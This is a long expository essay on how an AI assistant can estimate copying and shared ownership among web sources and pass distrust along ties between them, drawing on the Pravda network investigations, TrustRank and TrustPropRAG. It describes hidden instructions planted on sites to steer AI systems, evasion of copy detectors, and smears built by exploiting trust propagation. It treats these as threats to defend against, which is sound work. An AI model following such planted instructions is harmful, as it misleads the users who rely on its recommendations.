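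Suppose you hear only from Danny, who has spoken to Alex and Jessie. It still matters whether Alex and Jessie heard the same forecast. To add Danny to the network, you have to specify how likely he is to predict a storm given what they predict. Pilditch and colleagues set this at 70% if both predict a storm, 30% if neither does and 50% if they disagree. With these figures, however, Danny's prediction raises your credence from 50% to 57% whether Alex and Jessie used one forecast or two, so the network no longer discounts shared evidence.

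Pilditch and colleagues say this happens because Danny's table is the same in both cases, but the exact equality also depends on their symmetrical figures. If the 70% were 90%, the two cases would give 59.5% and 59.7%. Their main point still holds. The table describes what Danny does, not what he ought to do, and the network can't calculate how far he ought to discount two friends who may have heard the same forecast. Someone has to supply that answer from outside, although the network was meant to provide it. Working it out inside the network would mean treating Danny both as an observer with his own beliefs and as a node in someone else's diagram.

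There are practical obstacles too. Nobody fully knows who talks to whom, exact calculation becomes infeasible in large networks, and people who talk back and forth create loops, which standard Bayesian networks don't allow.

The argument applies only where the assistant can't see all the pages, so it doesn't affect A and its copy on C. Newspaper article E would be affected if the reporter also called two plumbers who had both read A. The assistant would see one article with three apparent sources and couldn't tell that all three trace back to A. But it may be able to estimate E's table from the newspaper's past accuracy, without reconstructing each conversation, because that record reflects how well its reporters check where their sources got their information.

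Details also help an assistant tell when several reports describe the same event. If three neighbours each tell you that John saw a bear on Tuesday at 10pm, you know that there was one sighting, but if they only say that "someone saw a bear", you may count three. Similarly, an assistant can recognise a repeated test result if articles name the test, the tester and the date, but not if they only say that "tests show that X is better".

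### Shared mistakes reveal copying

Many sites copy without admitting it, so an assistant often has to infer copying from the content. Agreement alone is poor evidence of copying, because two independent sites will agree whenever both are right. *Integrating Conflicting Data* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009) bases its method on the fact that there is usually one right answer and many wrong ones. Independent sites therefore seldom give the same wrong answer, which makes shared errors better evidence of copying.

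Suppose A and C both list how many months each filter cartridge lasts. Each site, when working independently, gets a figure wrong with probability ε = 0.2, and there are n = 10 equally likely wrong values. If one site copies from the other, it copies any given figure with probability c = 0.8. For each cartridge, the probabilities are:

| What the two sites show | If independent | If one copies | Likelihood ratio for copying |
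|---|---|---|---|
| The same right value | 0.64 | 0.768 | 1.2 |
| The same wrong value | 0.004 | 0.1608 | 40.2 |
| Different values | 0.356 | 0.0712 | 0.2 |

The 0.004 is the chance that both sites are wrong, 0.2 × 0.2, times the one-in-ten chance that the second has the same wrong value as the first. With copying, the chance of a shared error is 0.2 × 0.8, the probability that the original is wrong and the copier copies the error, plus a small chance of coincidence. In general, the ratio for a shared error is cn/ε + (1 − c). One shared error is about as strong evidence of copying as twenty shared truths.

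If the starting probability that one of the sites copies from the other is 0.2, it rises to 0.61 when they agree on ten cartridges and are right about all of them. It rises to 0.98 when they agree on all ten but are wrong about one. It rises only to 0.59 when they share seven right values and one wrong one but differ on the other two.

The 40 to 1 ratio depends on the wrong values being equally likely. If the manufacturer once printed a wrong figure in its manual, careless sites will repeat it without copying each other. With only one plausible wrong value, the ratio drops to about 4 to 1. For measurements, identical decimals suggest copying even when the figure is accurate, because two honest tests of a filter will rarely both find that it removes exactly 97.3% of the lead.

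Finding shared errors requires knowing the truth, which in turn requires knowing who copied, so Dong and colleagues alternate between estimating the two. In a small example with five sources on where five researchers worked, two of the sources had copied from a third, with some slips. Simple voting got three of the five researchers wrong. In the first round, the algorithm also put a probability of 0.87 on copying between the other two sources, which were independent, because they agreed on three researchers. Once the algorithm had provisional answers, those agreements all turned out to be correct, and the probability fell to 0.18. The probabilities for the three sources involved in copying stayed above 0.9, and the algorithm got four of the five researchers right.

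A test on real data used the author lists that 877 online bookshops gave for 1,263 books. The researchers checked 100 of the books, and simple voting was right for 71 of them. Allowing for copying raised this to 83, and also allowing for accuracy and near-matches raised it to 89. Being copied often was no evidence of quality, since voting among only the ten shops that others seemed to copy most got just 58% right.

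Dong and colleagues work out who copied from whom by comparing the shared material with the rest of each site. If C's own reviews are careful but the figures it shares with A are as sloppy as everything else on A, C probably copied from A. Dates can also help when an archive has old versions of both pages.

A manipulator who knows the method can evade it. In a simulation with 25 ordinary sources, 20 of them copiers, even 1,000 falsifiers who copied everything from one another couldn't get a single false value accepted. But six could if they copied only half of their other values and filled in the rest at random, and four could if their leader was accurate about everything else and they copied 80% of it. Language models have made such variation easy to produce, at least in the wording. So an assistant that finds no sign of copying among five reviews of X learns less than it would if the reviewers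 had no reason to hide it.

### How investigators connected the Pravda sites

The Pravda network is a group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in many languages. By late October 2026 it had published more than 15 million articles on 88 sites, according to *Introducing our new Pravda network dataset* (2026) by CheckFirst, a Finnish company that tracks the network.

VIGINUM's *Portal Kombat* (2024), a report by the French agency that monitors foreign interference online, started from one site, pravda-fr.com. Investigators found four sites for other countries with the same layout, code structure, outgoing links and Russian server address. Four of the five domains had the same registration date.

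VIGINUM then found 41 sites about Ukrainian towns that had the word "ZOV" in the same place in their code. These sites used the same favicon, the small icon in a browser tab, as the Pravda sites. Their server addresses all began with the same digits, so VIGINUM tried the 255 addresses in that range and found the one that served pravda-fr.com. It used the server addresses to find another 147 sites, some dating from 2013, bringing the total to 193.

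DFRLab's *Russia's so-called "Pravda" network expands worldwide* (2025), written with CheckFirst, presents evidence that TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea, was behind the network. TigerWeb's site shared a Google AdSense code, which identifies the account that receives the advertising money, with news sites that appear to be early versions of the network. Old copies of two sites displayed TigerWeb's logo, and the older and newer sites fetched articles through an identical internal interface. The EU sanctioned TigerWeb and its founder in July 2025.

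These clues vary in strength. A shared server address is weak evidence because hosting companies put many unrelated customers on one address, and some of the addresses that DFRLab lists belong to Cloudflare, whose servers handle traffic for millions of sites. A shared design can also be weak evidence, since one of the redesigned sites uses ColorMag, a ready-made design that anyone can install. A shared advertising account is much stronger, because few people want their income to go to a stranger. An investigator also shouldn't multiply the likelihood ratios of all the clues as if they were independent. The server and the registration dates are separate evidence, but the matching layout, code and favicon could all come from one copied template, so they are closer to one clue than to three.

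The sites have a common owner but differ in content. VIGINUM describes much of the material on the oldest ones as inoffensive local news about sport and festivals. They still aren't independent sources, because the network produces nothing original. It takes its articles from Telegram channels, Russian news agencies and the websites of local institutions, so a hundred Pravda pages with the same report may all come from one Telegram post.

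Researchers disagree about whether the network exists to influence chatbots. Some argue that chatbots cite it only because better sources are missing on obscure topics, as CheckFirst notes. The strength of the evidence for common control doesn't depend on who is right.

An assistant that sees only extracted text has almost none of this evidence, and may have to rely on style and opinion. A shared feature of style can be informative if few other sites have it. The word "ZOV" in an unusual place was a good clue, but thousands of review sites have a cheerful tone and a list of pros and cons. Shared opinions are usually even weaker evidence. If every site in A's network favours X, and half of all other sites do too, then favouring X only doubles the odds that a site belongs to the network, which raises a 1% probability to about 2%.

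### Who made the tie

Anyone can create some of these ties, including someone who wants to discredit an innocent site. A rival of the laboratory behind G could copy its report onto a spam site full of hidden instructions. Copy detection would then find a real tie between G and the spam site. A seller of filter Y could set up a review site that secretly tells AI systems to recommend X, in the hope that assistants will notice and trust X's maker less. If distrust followed every tie automatically, smearing a competitor would be easy and inexpensive.

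The assistant therefore needs to consider who could have made the connection. C's author chose to copy A, and E's reporter chose to quote it. The laboratory cannot control who copies its report, links to it or praises it. On forum D, one member chose to link to A, which may be a reason to distrust that member's posts but is little reason to distrust the rest of the thread.

Editors have added such links to Wikipedia. VIGINUM describes how an editor of the French edition cited two pravda-fr.com articles in a day-old page about the Red Sea. By March 2025, CheckFirst had found more than 1,900 links to Pravda sites across 44 language editions. An assistant should carefully check passages that cite these sites, but the links are not evidence that Wikipedia takes part in the operation.

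Evidence of common ownership is harder to plant. An AdSense code is visible in a page's source, so a prankster could paste someone else's into a spam site, though any advertising income would go to the victim. A tracking code can also spread by accident when somebody copies a page's entire source. Old records are more trustworthy. For example, TigerWeb's name was in the footers of some of the sites in 2018, six years before VIGINUM's report, when there was little reason to frame the company.

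Even a link that a site's own author chose is weak evidence of dishonesty. *Link by link* (Institute for Strategic Dialogue, 2025) found 919 outside sites that had linked to a Pravda article within a year. Analysts examined one page from each of the 303 English-language sites. On 81% of the pages, the author treated the article as a credible source, and on 3%, the author explained that it came from an influence operation. On another 5%, the link was in a peripheral place, such as a comment.

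The 303 sites that linked to Pravda articles included The Atlantic and Politico, as well as NewsGuard, which linked to one to warn readers about it. Only about 5% had their own ties to the Russian state or its influence operations. That share is probably far higher than among websites in general, so a link is some evidence of collusion. But an assistant that treated all 303 sites as accomplices would be wrong about roughly 95% of them. Most of the sites linked to Pravda because they were careless about their sources.

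### Sending trust and distrust along links

Search engines faced planted links long before AI assistants existed, because links raise a page's ranking and spammers create them in bulk. Search Engine Watch's *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank* reproduces the summary of an influential 2004 paper by Zoltán Gyöngyi and colleagues. In their method, experts first check a small set of pages by hand and pick out the reputable ones. The method then extends trust from those pages to the ones they link to, and so on, on the theory that good pages seldom link to spam. Starting from fewer than 200 reputable sites, it could filter out spam from a large part of the web.

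In each round, a page divides its trust equally among the pages it links to, with some loss on the way:

trust(p) = 0.85 × [sum of trust(q) / links(q) over all pages q that link to p] + 0.15 × seed(p)

Here links(q) is the number of links on page q, and seed(p) is p's share of the trust that the experts hand out, which is zero for any page they didn't select. The value 0.85 is a common choice. Trust flows only in the direction of the link, so a spammer gains no trust by linking to the laboratory and has to get a trusted page to link to him.

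Vijay Krishnan and Rashmi Raj presented the reverse method, Anti-Trust Rank, at AIRWeb (2006), a workshop on search-engine manipulation. It starts from known spam pages and spreads distrust backwards along links, to the pages that link to them. *Algoritma Anti TrustRank untuk Perangkingan Web Spam* explains the reasoning, which is that spam sites often belong to link farms, groups of sites that link to one another. In the filter example, distrust of A would spread to D, where someone linked to A. If A also linked to the laboratory to look respectable, the distrust would not spread to G.

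TrustRank and Anti-Trust Rank both treat a link as the act of the page that contains it, which prevents most attempts to discredit innocent sites by linking to them from spam. The rule fails when strangers can write on a page. A spammer who posts a link to a spam site in a trusted site's comments can gain trust for the spam site under TrustRank and damage the trusted site's reputation under Anti-Trust Rank. An assistant can avoid much of this problem by applying the rule to individual posts rather than whole sites, provided that it can tell a comment from an article.

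Reputation systems must also deal with members who openly declare distrust. In *Propagation of Trust and Distrust* (2004), Guha, Kumar and colleagues studied 800,000 ratings of trust and distrust among 130,000 people. They found that a few ratings per person were enough to predict with high accuracy whether one person would trust another. Trust is fairly easy to pass on, since if you trust Ann and she trusts Bob, you have some reason to trust Bob. But if you distrust Ann and she distrusts Bob, it isn't clear whether you should trust him, because he might be honest or they might both be dishonest.

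One rule that Guha and colleagues considered lets distrust travel a single step. If you distrust Ann, you ignore her opinions of everyone else and draw no conclusion about Bob. This also limits bad-mouthing, an attack in which dishonest members give honest ones bad ratings, because an attacker's ratings stop counting once people distrust him. A new account with no history can still do harm. Under this rule, hidden text on A calling the laboratory a fraud should neither lower nor raise an assistant's trust in G, even though an attack from a dishonest source might seem to count in G's favor.

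No single rule for how distrust should spread is generally accepted. In *A Novel Approach to Propagating Distrust*, Borgs, Chayes and colleagues say it is hard to find a model that is both logically consistent and psychologically plausible.

### Spreading trust among retrieved documents

Li and Chen (2026), in *Feedback-Assisted Trust Propagation over Document Relation Graphs for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, apply similar ideas to an assistant's document store. Their system, TrustPropRAG, gives every document a trust score τ between 0 and 1. It puts a positive tie between two documents if they have the same source or support each other, and a negative tie if they contradict each other. People mark some documents as reliable or unreliable. The system then chooses the scores that make the sum of these penalties as small as possible:

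- (τ₁ − τ₂)² for each positive tie, which pulls the two scores together
- (τ₁ + τ₂ − 1)² for each negative tie, which pushes one score up as the other goes down
- (τ − y)² for each marked document, where y is close to 1 if people marked it reliable and close to 0 if they marked it unreliable

Each tie has a weight that reflects the system's confidence that the tie is real. The scores affect which documents the assistant retrieves, and the model also receives them when it writes the answer.

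Li and Chen tested this on question sets to which they had added fluent false documents, with 30% of all documents marked. In one comparison, 51% of the top five documents were factual under ordinary retrieval. Using the marks without spreading them raised this to 62%. Spreading them through support and contradiction raised it to 79%, and adding the same-source ties raised it to 92%. The share of correct answers rose from 31% to 49%. In another test, the system still did better with marks than without them when 40% of the marks were wrong.

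The gain from 79% to 92% is probably too optimistic. The two question sets in that comparison don't record where documents came from, so Li and Chen simulated sources by grouping factual documents with each other and false documents with each other. No simulated source contained both kinds, whereas a forum or a hacked newspaper site would.

The positive ties also have no direction, which leaves the system open to smears. Suppose people have marked the laboratory's report G as reliable, and G has no ties, so its score is 1. A rival then publishes a page that repeats G's findings and adds hidden instructions, and people mark that page as unreliable. With all weights equal to 1 and marks of exactly 0 and 1, the scores with the smallest total penalty are 0.33 for the rival's page and 0.67 for G. With ten such pages, G's score drops to 0.17, although the laboratory has done nothing and every mark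 is correct.

If nobody had marked G, one such page would bring its score to 0. Li and Chen prove that a mark's influence has an upper limit, which shrinks with distance, but this limit can be very loose. In a chain of documents with only positive ties and a single mark, every document gets the marked document's score, however long the chain is.

Negative ties can backfire in the opposite way. If people mark page A as unreliable, any page that contradicts it gets a higher score, so a manipulator could promote a false page by publishing an even worse one that disagrees with it. Both pages can easily be wrong when there are more than two filters to choose from.

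Giving the ties a direction, as Anti-Trust Rank does, would stop the attack on G. The rival copied the laboratory's findings and not the reverse, so distrust of the rival's pages would not spread to G.

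## How much distrust should pass to a related source

Even if the assistant knew the direction of every tie, it would not know how much less to trust B, which shares an owner with A. Probability theory gives an answer that depends on a single number for each tie.

### The transfer rule

Write A for the hypothesis that site A is manipulative, and B for the same hypothesis about site B. Since the two sites have one owner, a site counts as manipulative here only if the owner uses that particular site for manipulation. One person can then run a manipulative site and a clean one. The tie strength is how much more probable B is if A is true than if A is false:

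tie strength = P(B given A) − P(B given not-A)

The assistant doesn't know for certain whether A is manipulative, so its probability for B is an average over both possibilities. Before and after an alarm on A, this average is:

P(B) = P(B given not-A) + tie strength × P(A)

P(B given alarm) = P(B given not-A) + tie strength × P(A given alarm)

Subtracting the first line from the second gives the rule:

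change in P(B) = tie strength × change in P(A)

If the tie strength is 0.5 and an alarm raises A's probability by 60 percentage points, B's probability rises by 30 points. If the assistant later learns that a visitor wrote the hidden text in a comment, A's probability falls again, and the same rule lowers B's.

The second line of the derivation assumes that if you already knew whether A was manipulative, hearing about the alarm wouldn't change your mind about B. Philosophers call this screening off. Roche and Shogenji, in *Dwindling Confirmation*, use a pack of cards to show how the inference can fail without this assumption. Learning that a card is a heart doubles the chance that it is a red jack, from 1/26 to 1/13. Learning that a card is a red jack doubles the chance that it is a diamond, from 1/4 to 1/2. But learning that a card is a heart reduces the chance that it is a diamond from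 1/4 to 0.

Identical hidden text on both sites also breaks the condition. Suppose the assistant is certain that A is manipulative, and that 65% of sites in B's position are manipulative when A is. The rule can't raise B's probability above 65%, because A's is already 100%. Then the assistant finds A's hidden sentence, word for word, on B. Suppose a manipulative B would carry this sentence half the time, and an innocent B would carry it one time in 100, perhaps because both sites bought the same infected template. The likelihood ratio is 50, so B's probability rises to 99%. The text is direct evidence about B, so the assistant should apply Bayes' rule to B as well as pass on what it learned about A.

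If a detector flags the same sentence on two related sources, the assistant should count the two flags as one warning, because a detector that wrongly flags the sentence on one source will wrongly flag it on the other.

### Tie strength and correlation

With a little algebra, the definition of tie strength becomes:

tie strength = [P(A and B) − P(A)P(B)] / [P(A)(1 − P(A))]

The numerator is the covariance of the two hypotheses, which is how much more often both are true than if they were independent. The correlation coefficient has the same numerator, but its denominator is the square root of P(A)(1 − P(A))P(B)(1 − P(B)). If A and B have the same base rate, the two denominators are equal, so the tie strength is the correlation. The tie strength is then also the same in both directions, so an alarm on B would affect A just as an alarm on A affects B.

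When base rates differ, a tie can be strong in one direction and weak in the other. Suppose that in 1,000 pairs, each a review site and a newspaper that quotes it, 50 of the sites are manipulative but only one of the newspapers is. Even if that newspaper quotes a manipulative site, the other 49 manipulative sites are quoted by newspapers that aren't manipulative. The tie strength from site to newspaper therefore can't exceed 0.02, while from newspaper to site it could be as high as 0.95. So an assistant that has good reason to think manipulative newspapers are very rare doesn't need to investigate how E's reporter came across A, because the alarm on A can add at most two percentage points to its suspicion of E.

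### Two sites with one owner

For B, the assistant can work out the tie strength from assumptions about owners. Let 5% of owners be bad, meaning that they are willing to manipulate AI systems routinely. A bad owner uses each of his sites for manipulation with probability 0.8, and any other owner does so with probability 0.01. Once you know which kind of owner you are dealing with, the sites are independent of each other. (All these figures are invented, and a later calculation varies them.)

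- The probability that A is manipulative is 0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0495, or about 5%.
- The probability that both sites are is 0.05 × 0.8² + 0.95 × 0.01² = 0.0321.
- If A is manipulative, the probability for B is therefore 0.0321/0.0495 = 0.648.
- If A is not, the probability for B is (0.0495 − 0.0321)/0.9505 = 0.018.

The tie strength is 0.648 − 0.018 = 0.63. It is less than 1 because even a bad owner leaves a fifth of his sites clean.

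The earlier alarm raised A from 5% to 74%, so the rule raises B by 0.63 × 0.69 = 0.44, from 5% to 49%. A weak alarm passes on little distrust, even through a strong tie. An alarm from a much less accurate detector raised A only to 15%, which would raise B to 11%.

There is a general formula for any two sources that share a cause. Let u be the probability that the cause is present, s the probability that a source has the trait in question if it is present, and t the probability if it is absent. The overall probability of the trait is r = us + (1 − u)t, and:

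tie strength = u(1 − u)(s − t)² / [r(1 − r)]

Putting in 0.05, 0.8 and 0.01 gives 0.63 again. Because of the squared term, a cause with only a moderate effect on each source creates a weak tie. If bad owners manipulated through each site with probability 0.2 instead of 0.8, the tie strength would drop to 0.09, although they would still be 20 times as likely as other owners to manipulate through any given site.

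The table applies the same alarm to other pages from the search. The probabilities in its second and third columns are again guesses, except for B's.

| Page | Probability if A is manipulative | If A is not | Tie strength | Before the alarm | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, same owner | 0.648 | 0.018 | 0.63 | 5% | 49% |
| F, maker of X | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.17 | 4% | 16% |
| D, the member who linked to A | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 1% | 4% |
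| C, the copying blog | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 3% | 4% |
| G, the laboratory | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 | 1% | 1% |

The guess of 5% for the forum member matches the share of Pravda-linking sites with their own ties to the Russian state or its operations. The laboratory's value of zero also applies in the case of the rival who republished its report with hidden instructions. Whether the rival is a manipulator has no bearing on whether the laboratory is, so G would stay at 1% even if there were ten such pages.

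### Distrust fades along a chain

Suppose a coupon site has no tie to A but shares an advertising partner with B, which is a tie of strength 0.3. If distrust of A reaches the coupon site only through B, the assistant applies the rule twice, so the tie strengths multiply. Distrust of the coupon site rises by 0.69 × 0.63 × 0.3 = 0.13, or 13 percentage points. After five ties of 0.63 in a row, only a tenth of the original change remains.

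Roche and Shogenji prove a more general version. In their chain, each statement supports the next, neither entails the other, and each link screens off what came before. The original evidence then always supports a later statement less than an earlier one, on all thirteen measures of support they list.

If a third site has the same owner as A and B, the owner connects it to A directly rather than in two steps, so it rises to 49%, as B did. The assistant has to count steps along the actual causes, not along the route by which it found the site.

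### What B's own record can do

The 49% probability that B is manipulative is based only on who owns B, so anything the assistant knows about B itself can change it. Suppose the assistant checks 20 of B's past reports against laboratory results or other solid evidence and finds all 20 correct. Assume each report is correct with probability 0.95 if B is honest and 0.80 if B is manipulative. Each correct report then multiplies the odds that B is manipulative by 0.80/0.95, or about 0.84, which is only slight evidence. Together, the 20 reports multiply the odds by (0.80/0.95)²⁰, or about 0.032, which lowers the probability from 49% to 3%.

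Seventeen correct reports are enough to return the probability that B is manipulative to its level before the alarm. A wrong report changes that probability much more than a correct one does, because wrong reports are four times as likely from a manipulative site (0.20 against 0.05). If one of the 20 reports were wrong, the probability would be 13%, and if two were wrong, it would be 41%. The calculation also assumes that the 20 reports are separate tests of B's honesty. If B took all 20 figures from one manufacturer's data sheet, they are closer to a single test.

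A good record on B also makes it less likely that the shared owner is bad, and so more likely that the alarm on A was false. In this example, the probability that the alarm was correct falls from 74% to 52%. If it had been confirmed that the owner planted the text on A, B's record would not reduce the assistant's distrust of A.

An owner of dishonest sites has a good reason to keep a respectable one too. Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985) models a person who must decide whether to trust someone whose motives are uncertain. Only actions can communicate reliability, so people benefit from building a reputation by consistently providing accurate and valuable information. In some situations, they then benefit from exploiting that reputation. Until a deceiver does so, his record is the same as an honest source's.

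Even a few such deceivers limit how much a good record can prove. Suppose one manipulative owner in ten is patient and keeps B as accurate as an honest site until the right moment to deceive, while the other nine behave as before. After 20 correct reports, the probability that B is manipulative is 11% instead of 3%. After 1,000 it would still be about 9%, because a record that long rules out nearly all careless manipulators but can't distinguish a patient one from an honest owner.

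The best evidence of honesty comes from occasions when a source would have gained by lying. B's owner had nothing to gain by giving a false pipe size, so a manipulative site would have got it right as often as an honest one, and the correct answer is no evidence either way (a likelihood ratio of 1). If B had ranked a filter first even though it earned its owner no commission, that would be stronger evidence. If honest sites do this half the time and manipulative ones one time in 20, a single such ranking reduces the odds of manipulation tenfold, as much as about 13 of the ordinary correct reports. An assistant should also give B's record on small questions more weight when asking it another small question than when a lot of money depends on the answer.

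Owners can also abandon a discredited site and start again under a new name, which computer scientists who study trust between software agents call whitewashing. Treating every newcomer as completely unreliable would defeat whitewashing, but Teacy, Luck and colleagues point out in *An Efficient and Versatile Approach to Trust and Reputation* that it would also penalise honest newcomers. Their system, HABIT, instead learns from experience how reliable newcomers usually are. It also looks for correlations within groups of agents it already knows, such as members of one organisation, and uses them to predict how a new member will behave. An assistant judging a new review site could similarly start from the record of other new review sites, then adjust for the owner if it can identify one.

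### A second culprit

Suppose the assistant has confirmed that site A is manipulative. The probability that a third site with the same owner is manipulative is then 65%. If the assistant also confirms that site B is manipulative, that probability rises to 80%, because the second discovery makes it more likely that the owner is one of the 5% who are bad. A bad owner uses each site for manipulation with probability 0.8. After A alone, the probability that the owner is bad is 81%, since a decent owner occasionally plants something too. After both, it is 99.7%.

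If a thorough check instead found B to be clean, the probability that the third site is manipulative would fall from 65% to 37%, because finding one site clean is evidence about related sites, just as finding one manipulative is.

The transfer rule handles one piece of news about one site, so an assistant can't add up its results for several sites. Confirming that A is manipulative raises the probability that the third site is manipulative by 60 percentage points, to 65%. Adding another 60 points for B would raise it to 125%, which is impossible. When several sites are found to be manipulative, the assistant has to update its belief about the owner and use that to predict the remaining sites.

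In this example, the probability that an owner's next site is manipulative can't exceed 80%, even after ten of the owner's sites have proved manipulative, because the calculation assumes that bad owners use manipulation on only four sites in five. A person who had seen ten out of ten would begin to doubt that assumption. For the assistant to doubt it too, the model needs another level that treats the rate as uncertain.

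### Learning the tie strength from data

In a hierarchical model, each group has its own rate, and the model learns the distribution of those rates from many groups. Kemp, Perfors and Tenenbaum (2007) use such models in *Learning overhypotheses with hierarchical Bayesian models* to explain how people acquire overhypotheses, which are general expectations that limit the specific hypotheses a learner considers. Their example involves bags of black and white marbles. If every bag you have emptied held marbles of a single colour, and you draw one black marble from a new bag, you can infer that the rest are probably black. If the earlier bags were all mixed, you can infer much less from one black marble.

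The owners of websites are like the bags. Let θ be the share of an owner's sites that are manipulative, and suppose that θ varies between owners according to a beta distribution, a standard family of curves for unknown proportions with two parameters, α and β. Then:

average share of manipulative sites = α/(α + β)

tie strength between two sites with one owner = 1/(α + β + 1)

When α + β is small, most owners have values of θ near 0 or 1, so each owner's sites are nearly all clean or nearly all manipulative, and the tie strength is close to 1. When α + β is large, all owners have similar values of θ, and the tie strength is close to 0. An assistant can estimate the base rate and the tie strength together by fitting α and β to owners whose sites it has already examined.

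Setting α + β to 0.587 reproduces the 5% base rate and the tie strength of 0.63. After one culprit, the probability that a further site is also a culprit is 65%, as before. After two it is 78%, close to the earlier 80%, but after ten it rises to 95%, while the earlier model's figure stays at about 80%. Models with the same tie strength can therefore give different predictions for large networks. This difference matters more for the Pravda sites than the exact strength of any one tie, because investigators have already examined dozens of them.

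A simple count also works if there are enough data. Suppose the records cover 2,000 owners with two sites each. In 64 cases both sites are manipulative, in 70 only one is, and in 1,866 neither is. Of the 198 manipulative sites, 128 (65%) have a manipulative partner. Of the 3,802 other sites, 70 (2%) have one. The difference between the two rates is again 0.63.

For a rarer kind of tie, such as a shared tracking code, the assistant might know of only three pairs, and a count from so few could easily give a tie strength of 0 or 1 by luck. A hierarchical model with a further level for kinds of tie would pull the estimate towards what is typical of similar ties, and pull less as more pairs came in. Such a model can also learn which features to ignore. Young children tend to extend a new word to objects of the same shape and pay less attention to colour. *Hierarchical generalization* explains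 that this makes sense because objects of one kind usually share a shape and often differ in colour. An assistant could similarly learn that a shared owner matters a lot and a shared hosting company hardly at all.

The data may be misleading, however, because investigators such as VIGINUM start from a known culprit and look for its partners. Pairs in which both sites are manipulative are therefore more likely to be recorded than pairs in which one is innocent. An assistant that learned only from published investigations would overestimate the strength of most ties. It would do better with a random sample of sites that have a common owner, including the many that nobody had reason to investigate.

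Uncertainty about the base rate is enough to create a weak tie between unrelated sources. If the assistant's beliefs about the rate of manipulation among water-filter review sites follow a beta distribution with α = 1 and β = 19, the average is 5% and the tie strength between any two of these sites is 1/21, or about 0.05. The alarm on A would then raise the probability that an unrelated review site is manipulative from 5% to 8%, because it suggests that manipulation may be more common among these sites than the assistant thought. It gives no reason to suspect the laboratory, which isn't a review site.

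### Sources with a shared background

The mathematics used in these examples for manipulation by sites with a shared owner also applies to reliability, for example when several experts trained at one school. Bovens and Hartmann (2002), in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, compared repeated readings from one instrument with readings from independent instruments. Repeated readings have a tie strength of 1, because an instrument that is unreliable for one reading is unreliable for the next, while independent instruments have a tie strength of 0. Claveau, in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, criticised the comparison for leaving out everything between full independence and full dependence.

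The two philosophers' 2003 book includes a model that covers the middle ground. Each source is either reliable or a randomizer, as before, but its chance of being reliable depends on a background that all the sources share. The background is good with probability u. A source is reliable with probability s if the background is good and t if it is bad. Suppose n sources all confirm a claim with a starting credence of h, and randomizers confirm with probability a. To shorten the formula, let S = s + (1 − s)a and T = t + (1 − t)a, the chances that a source with a good or a bad background confirms a true claim. Then:

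reliability of each source = h[usSⁿ⁻¹ + (1 − u)tTⁿ⁻¹] / {h[uSⁿ + (1 − u)Tⁿ] + (1 − h)[u((1 − s)a)ⁿ + (1 − u)((1 − t)a)ⁿ]}

The denominator is the total probability of n confirmations, and the numerator is the part of that probability where the source is reliable. The numerator has no term for false claims because a reliable source never confirms one.

The table uses h = 0.3, a = 0.9 and a starting reliability of 0.5. For the shared background, u = 0.5, s = 0.9 and t = 0.1, which makes the tie strength 0.64.

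| Confirmations | Reliability, separate backgrounds | Reliability, shared background | Belief in the claim, separate | Belief in the claim, shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| 3 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.80 | 0.58 |

The first source loses credibility when it confirms an improbable claim, and regains some when other sources agree. It regains less if the sources share a background, because sources from the same bad school could all be answering at random. Someone who thought the three sources were unconnected, and then learned that they came from the same school, should lower their estimate of the sources' reliability from 0.42 to 0.33 and their belief in the claim from 0.80 to 0.58.

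### Do people make this adjustment?

Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch (2020) tested whether people's judgments follow this pattern in *The Impact of Partial Source Dependence on Belief and Reliability Revision*. In each of two experiments, 100 people from the UK and US read expert predictions of two events. Three economists predicted an improbable event, a UK stock market crash within six months, and three biologists predicted a probable one, growth of Norway's salmon population within five years. All the experts expressed complete certainty. Participants rated each event's probability and the experts' reliability at the start and after each prediction.

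Participants in the first experiment initially gave the crash a 32% probability, although the text put the historical figure at 5%. They rated economists' reliability at 0.60. After the first economist predicted a crash, they thought a crash more likely but the economist less reliable. The economist's rating recovered as others agreed. Madsen and colleagues found very strong evidence for both changes in the rating, with Bayes factors (likelihood ratios for an effect against no effect) of about 11,000 for the fall and over 100 billion for the recovery. By the end, participants rated the first economist about as reliable as the other two, even though the first had said nothing new.

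Participants then learned that the three experts had gone to the same school and used the same models. Half read that the school was excellent, and half that it was sloppy and out of date. For the biologists, only the bad school lowered reliability and belief in the claim. For the economists, both schools lowered them, but the bad school lowered them more.

The averages come from an earlier study with almost the same design, Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch (2018), in *Partial source dependence and reliability revision*. Each of its 100 participants considered both schools in turn:

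| | After three reports | School is good | School is bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists' reliability | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| Belief in a crash | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.32 |
| Biologists' reliability | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.50 |
| Belief in salmon growth | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.64 |

The drop after a good school is odd, because in the shared-reliability model, learning that the background is good should make each source more credible. With the figures used above, reliability would rise from 0.42 to 0.91. A likely explanation is that the participants also learned that the economists all followed the same theories. Even an excellent theory can be wrong about a particular crash, and then everyone who relies on it will be wrong. This shared risk of error would be a reasonable ground for thinking the crash less likely, but it is a different kind of dependence from the one in the model.

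The second experiment of 2020 comes closer to an assistant's usual situation, because participants learned whether the experts had gone to the same school but not whether the schooling was any good. For the stock market, the 51 people in the same-school group lowered their belief in the crash (a Bayes factor of 23) and their rating of the economists (105). The 49 in the different-schools group did neither, and their Bayes factors (0.22 and 0.32) mildly favour no change. The direct comparison between the groups was less clear, with no significant difference for the economists' reliability. For the salmon there was a significant difference, though the evidence on reliability was modest (a Bayes factor of 4).

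These results show that people's ratings move in the right direction when they learn of a shared background, but not whether the ratings move by the right amount. Madsen and colleagues never asked participants for their own values of a, u, s and t, so there is no correct answer to compare the ratings with.

### When the tie strength is unknown

An assistant will often know the tie strength only roughly. The table shows how much the tie strength affects distrust of B, given the same 5% base rate and alarm on A. The last column also takes into account the 20 correct reports, assuming there are no patient deceivers.

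| Tie strength | B after the alarm | B after 20 correct reports as well |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 0.2% |
| 0.1 | 12% | 0.4% |
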